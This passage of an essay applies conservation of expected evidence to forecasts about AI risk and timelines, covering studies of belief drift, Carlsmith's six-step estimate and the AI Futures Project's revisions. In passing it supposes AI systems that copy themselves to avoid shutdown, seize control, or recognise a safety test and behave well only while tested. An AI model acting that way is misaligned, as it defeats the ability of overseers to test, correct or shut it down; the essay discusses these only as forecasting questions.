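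Kim and colleagues also trained the models to make their early predictions match the average of their later ones. This training makes a model adopt its expected shift in advance, which assumes that the later credence is better. It greatly reduced the drift and left accuracy about the same. With the five starting answers added, the trained Llama model's probabilities were closer to how often it was right than its ordinary answers were on all three tests. With only one starting answer, they were further off than the ordinary answers on two of the three. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing these shifts makes a model consistent with itself but does not guarantee that its probabilities are well calibrated.

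This design excludes outside information more strictly than the Martingale Score experiments do, but the model writes no arguments between its answers, so the design leaves out most of what people mean by thinking. Kim and colleagues report only preliminary results for sequences that include worked solutions.

Neither study provides much evidence about models trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that reaches good answers. DeepSeek R1 is the only model of this type in the Martingale Score tables, and it showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically. All the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the measured slopes may not describe the reasoning models people use now.

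### People who argue about AI for weeks

Studies of people thinking about AI risk are smaller, and their participants get new information as well as time to think. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The AI experts gave human extinction from AI this century a much higher probability than the superforecasters did. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

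The writer Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months might be too little time for anyone to absorb the arguments while also discussing a dozen other questions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's next project, which dealt only with AI and gave people more time to think about it. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

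Participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and talked online and in video calls. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median probability before | 0.10% | 25% |
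| Median probability after | 0.12% | 20% |

These medians show how little the disagreement shrank, but they are poor evidence about expected shifts. A group's median can fall while its average credence stays the same, for example if people near the middle lower their forecasts a little and someone at the top raises theirs a lot. A test would need every participant's forecast before and after.

Even a real convergence of the averages might not show that thinking brought the groups together. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so some of them had probably joined when their views were unusually extreme for them, or had reported a slightly more extreme number than they would have given on another day. Such people tend to give more moderate numbers when asked again, even if they haven't thought about the question since. The same effect makes random errors in the judge's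 scores reduce the slope.

Some forecasts also changed because of news. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That was new information about the world, and they might have revised their forecasts just as much without taking part in the project. Many other participants also didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

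Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the small changes don't seem to come from a failure to understand the other side. But concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast the future and said that demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities would move them more. A sceptic who thinks that theoretical arguments rarely justify changing a forecast should barely change hers after 80 hours of them, and she could have predicted this at the start.

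### What participants expected to learn

The project also asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions about future events that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their credence in catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical good crux with a concerned person whose credence is 25%. She gives the crux event a 20% chance, and her credence would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, so her expected shift is zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

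One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Two people can both expect their disagreement to narrow even if neither expects her own view to shift. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1%. She gives some other event a 20% chance, and would move to 3% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. On average, she expects to stay at 1%. A concerned colleague who gives the event an 80% chance expects the sceptic to rise to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.5% on average. The colleague expects this rise because they disagree about how likely the event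 is, and the sceptic has no reason to move until she learns whether it happens.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. It could also mean that their peers had thought of something new. A person who hears only that a trusted colleague has moved from 10% to 30% may be unable to tell which happened, but either way the change is an observation for her.

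The cruxes concern observations, but one could ask the same questions about thinking. Before the eight weeks began, each participant could have written down the forecast she expected to hold at the end, assuming no important news. The difference between that number and her starting forecast would be her expected shift, which none of the other measures here captures directly. Her final forecast would then show how accurate her prediction was. Randomly assigning participants to think for a long or a short time would help separate the effects of thinking from those of news, since both groups would live through the same events.

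Comparing people who have thought about AI risk for different lengths of time isn't enough to show whether reasoning predictably shifts their probabilities. People who already find the danger plausible are likely to spend more time on it, so a higher p(doom) among those who have thought longest could be a cause of their thinking rather than a result.

One person could also run a version of the test on herself. If the forecaster considered a new, unrelated argument each week and the variant's numbers applied each time, her revisions would show an average rise of 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. After about 16 weeks, her average rise would typically be two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the variant's rate of movement, she would need nearly ten years to use Augenblick and Rabin's main test safely. But a rare large fall that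 would offset the small rises might easily not occur within 16 weeks.

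## Unfinished arguments about AI catastrophe and AI timelines

Some people who publish forecasts about AI also explain why they change them. Unlike a list of dates and percentages, these explanations can show how much of a change came from thinking and how much from news. They sometimes also show whether the forecaster could have made the change sooner.

### What thinking can settle

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divides the catastrophe into six steps and gives each a credence, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

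| Step, in brief | Credence | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, acts and outperforms people becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Observation |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Observation, much of it already available |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | Argument and experiment |
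| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% | Observation |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | Mostly argument, since observation would come too late |
| Losing control in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Thinking about what matters |

The credences multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds this to 5% and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the six steps.

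Most of the steps need both thought and observation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with similar claims and reviews the evidence for those claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Only studying actual systems can establish this, but a person can work out in advance what would follow from it. For example, a system that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested.

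People often fail to draw such consequences. In November 2026, the research group METR reported that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that many readers concluded that AI would soon fully automate this research. He thinks they missed that progress is now also more likely to keep accelerating after full automation. Readers who agree with him can correct their forecasts without waiting for more data.

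Thinking can also expose a flaw in an argument. For example, if doubts about the fourth step already include some of the doubts about the fifth, multiplying the two steps' probabilities counts those doubts twice and makes the result too low. But thinking alone can't show how fast companies will improve their systems.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith had not stated the chance of catastrophe if the relevant systems become possible, but his numbers imply that it is 5.1% / 65%, or about 7.9%. If people also have strong incentives to build those systems, the chance is about 9.9%.

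Soon after publishing the report in 2021, Carlsmith decided that 8% was too low. He expected to be much more frightened than that if he faced machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. In May 2022 he wrote in a note added to the report that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. If he still gave the first step 65%, his credence in catastrophe given such systems was above 15%.

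Carlsmith's division by 65% was pure reflection, and it only showed him a conflict between 8% and the fear he expected to feel. He still had to decide which to trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't adopt the higher figure while she is still on the ground. Carlsmith considered this comparison but trusted his later self more, mainly because that self would have seen the systems. This relied on a judgement he could not derive from his numbers, that his later self would not be impaired.

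We can't tell how much of his revision came from this reflection, because AI also advanced during the year before he added the note. Carlsmith was unsure whether the new evidence justified more than doubling his estimate. If he expected in 2021 that his estimate would stay the same on average, he could have given an increase that large at most a 50% chance. He suggested that he may have been wrong in 2021, and he didn't think respect for an earlier estimate should stop anyone from correcting it.

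He could reasonably have expected a smaller rise. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would become possible, which would raise his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, and a 35% chance that they wouldn't, which would lower it to about zero. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.65 × 7.9% = 5.1%, the same as his current estimate. Someone whose fears depend on a technology that will probably arrive should therefore expect to become more worried as it does, but she has no reason to raise her estimate before then. If she starts with his numbers and jumps to 20% when the systems arrive, she must also have changed her mind about the later steps.

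### Mistakes in a timeline model

A larger change came from reasoning about AI timelines. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* together with a model of when AI would automate programming. The group replaced that model in December with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Both models estimate when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's programmers even if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the estimated date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

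| Change to the model | Approximate delay | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development less before the milestone | 2 years | Correcting the reasoning |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year | Correcting the reasoning |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | New projections, for unstated reasons |
| Other settings | 1 year | At least 0.6 years from slower progress than expected |

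About three of the five years therefore came from thinking. The old model had assumed, for example, that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, although in practice improvements get harder to find. The project's members said they hadn't realised they were assuming this, which they could have discovered in April without any new data.

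Lifland had foreseen some of the change. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in April 2025 his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the versions of the model gave, because he allowed for the chance that the model rested on a confusion or left something out. He could adopt this expected shift early without knowing what the mistakes were, because he only needed to know which way they would probably push the date on average.

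### Kokotajlo's shorter requirement

In April 2026 the project reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put his median for an *automated coder* in late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028, about 18 months earlier.

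The forecast relied on METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought that an automated coder would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new model from Anthropic.

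The update doesn't give the effect of each change, but a reply by Lifland allows a rough estimate. According to the AI Futures Project, changing the doubling time in Kokotajlo's model from 4 months to 4.5 moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from June to October 2028. Raising the required task length from one year to Lifland's figure of 125 years then delays it another 14 months, to December 2029.

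Going from 1 to 125 takes about seven doublings, so each takes two months on average. Going from 1 to 3 takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over three months at that rate. But later doublings are faster in the model, so the first two probably take longer than average. At the current rate of 4.5 months each, 1.6 doublings would take about seven months. Cutting the requirement from three years to one therefore probably accounts for between three and seven of the 18 months.

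The faster doubling time can account for most of the rest. If changing the doubling time by half a month moves the forecast by four months, changing it by one and a half months moves the forecast by about a year. This estimate is rough because the effects overlap and may not be proportional.

This division doesn't separate thinking from observation, because each change involved some of both. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the doubling time partly because METR revised its measurements and tested new models, and partly because they analysed the existing data further. Only the further analysis counts as thinking, and the update doesn't show how much it contributed.

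Kokotajlo shortened the required horizon in response to a new model, Opus 4.6, but he also changed his mind about what the measurements mean. The model affected his forecast twice, first as a new point on METR's trend and then as a reason to require a shorter horizon. This isn't necessarily double counting, because if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, then a given horizon indicates a more useful model than he had thought.

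He could have done some of this rethinking without Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a bug takes an hour. Large software projects mostly consist of smaller pieces, so an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might make progress on a project of any size, though she doubts this would work completely. Her argument depends on how people organise software projects, which people already knew before 2026, and accepting it would be a reason to require a shorter horizon.

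### Expecting one's own next revision

In the December update, Kokotajlo had predicted that he would revise his forecast towards somewhat shorter timelines. He wrote that he had private information pushing him in that direction "in expectation", and that he planned to make the revision within about three months, once he knew more. He kept his median where it was.

This could be consistent, if he also thought that a much larger move towards longer timelines was possible but unlikely.

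However, "in expectation" usually refers to an average. If he expected his credence to rise on average, he should have raised it in December or distrusted the information. He did make some allowance by widening his distribution, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. But he also gave more weight to very late dates, and he listed several reasons for caution that pushed the other way. His explanation doesn't make clear whether he still expected a shift after these adjustments. His median can't settle this, because a forecaster can expect her median to move even when she doesn't expect her credence for any date to change. To check, she would need to state her credence for a fixed date and what she expects that credence to be, on average, three months later.

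### Correcting for past errors

Repeated errors in one direction seem to be a good reason to expect another. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She wrote in the title of her post that she had underestimated AI "again".

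If Cotra expects her next forecast to be too low on average as well, she should raise it now by the average amount she expects to miss by. After that, her record gives her no further reason to expect an upward shift. She may still expect to be wrong, but her errors should balance on average. She had already made a small correction in January, when she raised the long-run trend's estimate of somewhat less than 20 hours to 24 because progress might have sped up. That correction was in the right direction but much too small.

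The bias also has to be in forecasts of the same quantity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions of scores on standard tests. It advises that overshooting shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much, though some individuals may need to. It also points out that people can have long timelines because they think test scores are a poor guide to human-level AI, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly. Errors in predicting the scores don't show that these people's timelines are wrong.

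Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes shows how a reasonable correction can fail. It had worked in 2025, so he used it again in the new model, and in December it was the main reason he moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he still made an allowance, but a smaller one than in 2025 because its members had tested the new model better. Three months later, the surprise was in the opposite direction, toward an earlier date.

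METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expected a *superhuman AI researcher*, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

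Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who made a major change because of METR's report must have made a mistake earlier. But a large change doesn't by itself show an earlier mistake. Suppose someone gave such a report a 4% chance of appearing, and gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 an 80% chance if it did. The possibility of the report then contributed only 0.04 × 80% = 3.2 points to her earlier credence in a superhuman researcher by that date, so that credence could consistently have been 10% in October and 80% in November. Someone who gave the report a 50% chance could at most have doubled her credence without being inconsistent.

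Mowshowitz has a better argument about the 4% itself. AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that many of the changes look like people making up for an earlier failure to change. If so, the mistake was giving the report too low a probability, and thinking more about public statements could have corrected it.

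Lifland and colleagues took the possible futures that their existing model had generated and kept only those with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. They could have made the same calculation in August and published it as a forecast conditional on such a speed-up being found. They needed METR only to learn that the condition was met. They also looked for errors in the model that would explain why the speed-up was unexpected, but reached no firm conclusion, so that part of their thinking remains unfinished.

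The observation is also uncertain. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, and OpenAI's richer data on a similar measure showed only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on test scores greatly overestimate how well AI does real work, and that the gap is growing. Someone who always moved her timeline earlier because capabilities had surprised her before would be assuming that this evidence won't outweigh the evidence for shorter timelines.

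### A one-sided search for arguments

Another reason to expect a shift is that other people chose which arguments one has heard. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere made this objection to the case for AI risk. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't. Even if every argument is good, their number and quality may reflect the effort spent looking for them more than the danger of AI. The troll who misled a mathematician using only correct proofs is an extreme example of this kind of selection.

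Suppose the forecaster at 10% reads a persuasive argument for catastrophe. If she thinks an argument this good is five times as likely to exist if the danger is real, her odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, and her credence rises to 36%. But then she remembers that clever people have spent years looking for such arguments. She now thinks they had a 90% chance of finding one this persuasive if the danger is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The argument is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so her credence should rise from 10% to about 14%.

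Once she allows for the search, she can expect to hear many more arguments for danger next year without expecting her credence to rise. Since she predicted that they would arrive, she should raise her credence only if they are better than such a search would usually produce, and lower it if they are worse.

She may also think that a fair search for counterarguments would lower her credence by three points on average. If so, she should lower it by three points now. If capable people then looked hard for flaws and found only weak ones, she should raise it above the corrected figure. If she lowers her p(doom) because counterarguments may be missing, but would not raise it after a search failed to find them, she is counting the search only when it lowers her estimate.

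Defenders of the case for AI risk can reply that people who find a claim absurd rarely write long refutations of it, so a shortage of careful counterarguments is weak evidence that good ones remain to be found. Companies that sell AI also have an interest in arguments that it is safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group listened to sceptics for eight weeks, and its median was still 20%. These replies affect the size and perhaps the direction of the correction, but we still need to ask how the arguments were found.

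Lifland tried such a correction. In 2021 his median for artificial general intelligence was 2060, partly because he discounted the views of people who work on AI and AI safety, assuming they are selected for short timelines. By April 2025 his median was 2031. He attributes several of the changes to faster progress than he had expected, so the original discount may have been reasonable given what he knew. He has forgotten exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but he thinks it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines, which is the kind of influence the discount was meant to remove. If he had already counted those people's opinions, hearing them more often gave him no further reason to move.

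### "Any fact would move me in the same direction"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised conservation of expected evidence, later made a remark that seems to contradict it. He was criticising forecasts of AI timelines that estimate how much computing the human brain does and assume that AI will need a similar amount. He thought that anyone who knew how brains and AI systems use computation would see that the comparison was useless, and that people should be able to change their minds about it before they know the details. In his experience, someone who learns about a subject may realise that almost any specific fact would have changed their view in the same direction.

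*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* argues that the remark applies the rule correctly. If every fact a person might learn would raise her credence, she should expect it to rise, and so should raise it before learning any of them.

For example, suppose she is 60% confident that the comparison with brains is useless, and she will learn one of three equally likely facts, which would move her to 62%, 65% or 71%. The average is 66%, so she should move to 66% now. She can then no longer say that any fact would move her in the same direction, because the first two would lower her confidence and the third would raise it. A person who keeps saying this either has not moved far enough or is wrong about how she would respond.

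The word "almost" matters because, as one reader of the post pointed out, a few rare facts that would push her estimate much further the other way can bring the average back to where she started. Someone who notices only the direction of the likely facts might raise her estimate when she has no reason to.

Another reader gave the planning fallacy as an everyday example. People often predict how long a project will take as if nothing will go wrong, even though they would say something probably will if asked. Suppose a project takes 10 weeks if it goes smoothly, and 14, 16 or 20 weeks depending on which of three setbacks occurs. If the four outcomes are equally likely, the average is 15 weeks. Someone who predicts 10 weeks would lengthen her estimate if she learned of any of the setbacks, and she can lengthen it without knowing which one will happen.

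Forecasters have reasoned similarly about AI. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote that unknown factors should make his median later. But for a project as large as automating AI research, unknown factors can include unexpected help as well as setbacks, and METR's report three months later suggested some such help. This reasoning requires the forecaster to have considered a representative sample of the facts. If she has thought only of obstacles, her conclusion is no more reliable than one from a one-sided search.

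### Possibilities nobody has listed

At the end of his December forecast, Kokotajlo wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to change his mind because of "arguments I haven't thought of yet". The averaging equation needs a list of what he might learn, but he can't list these arguments. Thinking of one would be awareness growth.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she should keep the ratios between her old credences. For any two old possibilities A and B:

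P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

This is the reverse of conditioning, because it adds a possibility and scales the others down.

Suppose the forecaster's p(doom) of 10% consists of 6% for AI systems seizing control and 4% for people misusing them. The other 90% is for a future she had pictured as safe. She then thinks of a third route to catastrophe, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back. If she gives it 5%, her other probabilities each shrink by a twentieth, to 5.7%, 3.8% and 85.5%, and her p(doom) becomes 14.5%. If the 90% had instead covered every future without a seizure of control or misuse, it would already have included the new route. The 5% would then come entirely out of the 90%, and her p(doom) would become 15%.

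The rule doesn't require her to choose 5%, and it gives her no basis for expecting the rise, because her old credences didn't cover the new route. If she usually thinks of new dangers more readily than new safeguards, her p(doom) may rise with each new danger even though she follows the rule every time.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests something he had never considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for him. This makes an affair less likely relative to the two just being good friends.

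The same can happen with AI. Suppose the forecaster thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. She expects a safe system always to pass a safety test and a dangerous one to pass 25% of the time. The system passes, so her credence that it is safe rises to 80%. She then realises that a dangerous system might recognise the test and behave well because of it. If she thinks half of dangerous systems would do this, the probability that a dangerous system passes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%, and her credence that this one is safe falls to about 62%. The ratio of "safe" to "dangerous" has fallen from 4:1 to 1.6:1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would wrongly have kept it at 4:1 because both were on her list from the start.

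### Reserving credence for the unknown

A natural remedy is to reserve some probability for possibilities one hasn't thought of, as Carlsmith does by adding a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his six steps. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who know they are unaware of some things.

Suppose the forecaster reserves 8% for unlisted possibilities and thinks half of that would be catastrophic. Her listed possibilities still carry a 10% risk but now have only 92% of her credence, so her p(doom) is 0.92 × 10% + 4% = 13.2%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a week's thought will turn up a new danger, which would raise her estimate to 16.2%. If it doesn't, she should be slightly reassured and lower her estimate to 12.2%. Her expected estimate after the week is 0.25 × 16.2% + 0.75 × 12.2% = 13.2%.

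So the reserve can restore an expected shift of zero. She can list "I think of a new danger" as a possibility without describing the danger in advance, but she has to decide how large the reserve should be and how much of it to assign to catastrophe. She could look at how often new ideas have changed her forecasts, and by how much, but she has few comparable cases. If she sets the reserve so low that she expects to keep adding to it, her expected shift is no longer zero.

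A reserve for new outcomes also doesn't cover Steele and Stefánsson's problem, because realising that a system might recognise a test moves credence between outcomes that were already listed. To allow for this, the forecaster must estimate the average effect of new ideas, whatever they are, on her overall credence. The bookmaker's bets on her later credence require only this estimate.

Her later credence must also concern the same claim as her earlier one. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people say humanity is "no longer in control" when they mean extinction, while others mean something much milder. A person who decides that gradual loss of influence counts as catastrophe may double her p(doom) without changing her mind about what will happen. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.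 Its members had not previously agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so the dates it gave before and after the announcement may be forecasts of different things.

### Is re-weighing evidence covered at all?

Some people think conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to these cases. They argue that the rule is about new evidence, and that someone who reweighs old evidence or builds a better model of it hasn't received any. In their view, using the word "update" both for responding to new evidence and for rethinking old evidence makes it look as if the same rule applies to both.

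A comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good example of what they have in mind. The commenter first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After rechecking his numbers, he decided his timelines should be slightly longer and said he was close to Lifland on the main milestones. He attributed the change mostly to thinking more carefully, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. He doesn't mention any new evidence, so it would be odd to say he had broken a rule about evidence. He also gave no sign of having expected this shift, so he had no expected shift to adopt when he wrote the first comment.

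The view is right about the usual proof, which averages over possible pieces of evidence. But the bookmaker will still make 3.5 cents from the forecaster in the variant even if she spends her week only re-weighing what she already knows. She can reply that the re-weighing will reflect her mood and not her reasons, in which case she should keep her 10% and distrust the later figure. If she thinks the re-weighing will improve her forecast, she can't justify staying at 10% until Friday by saying she has no new evidence.
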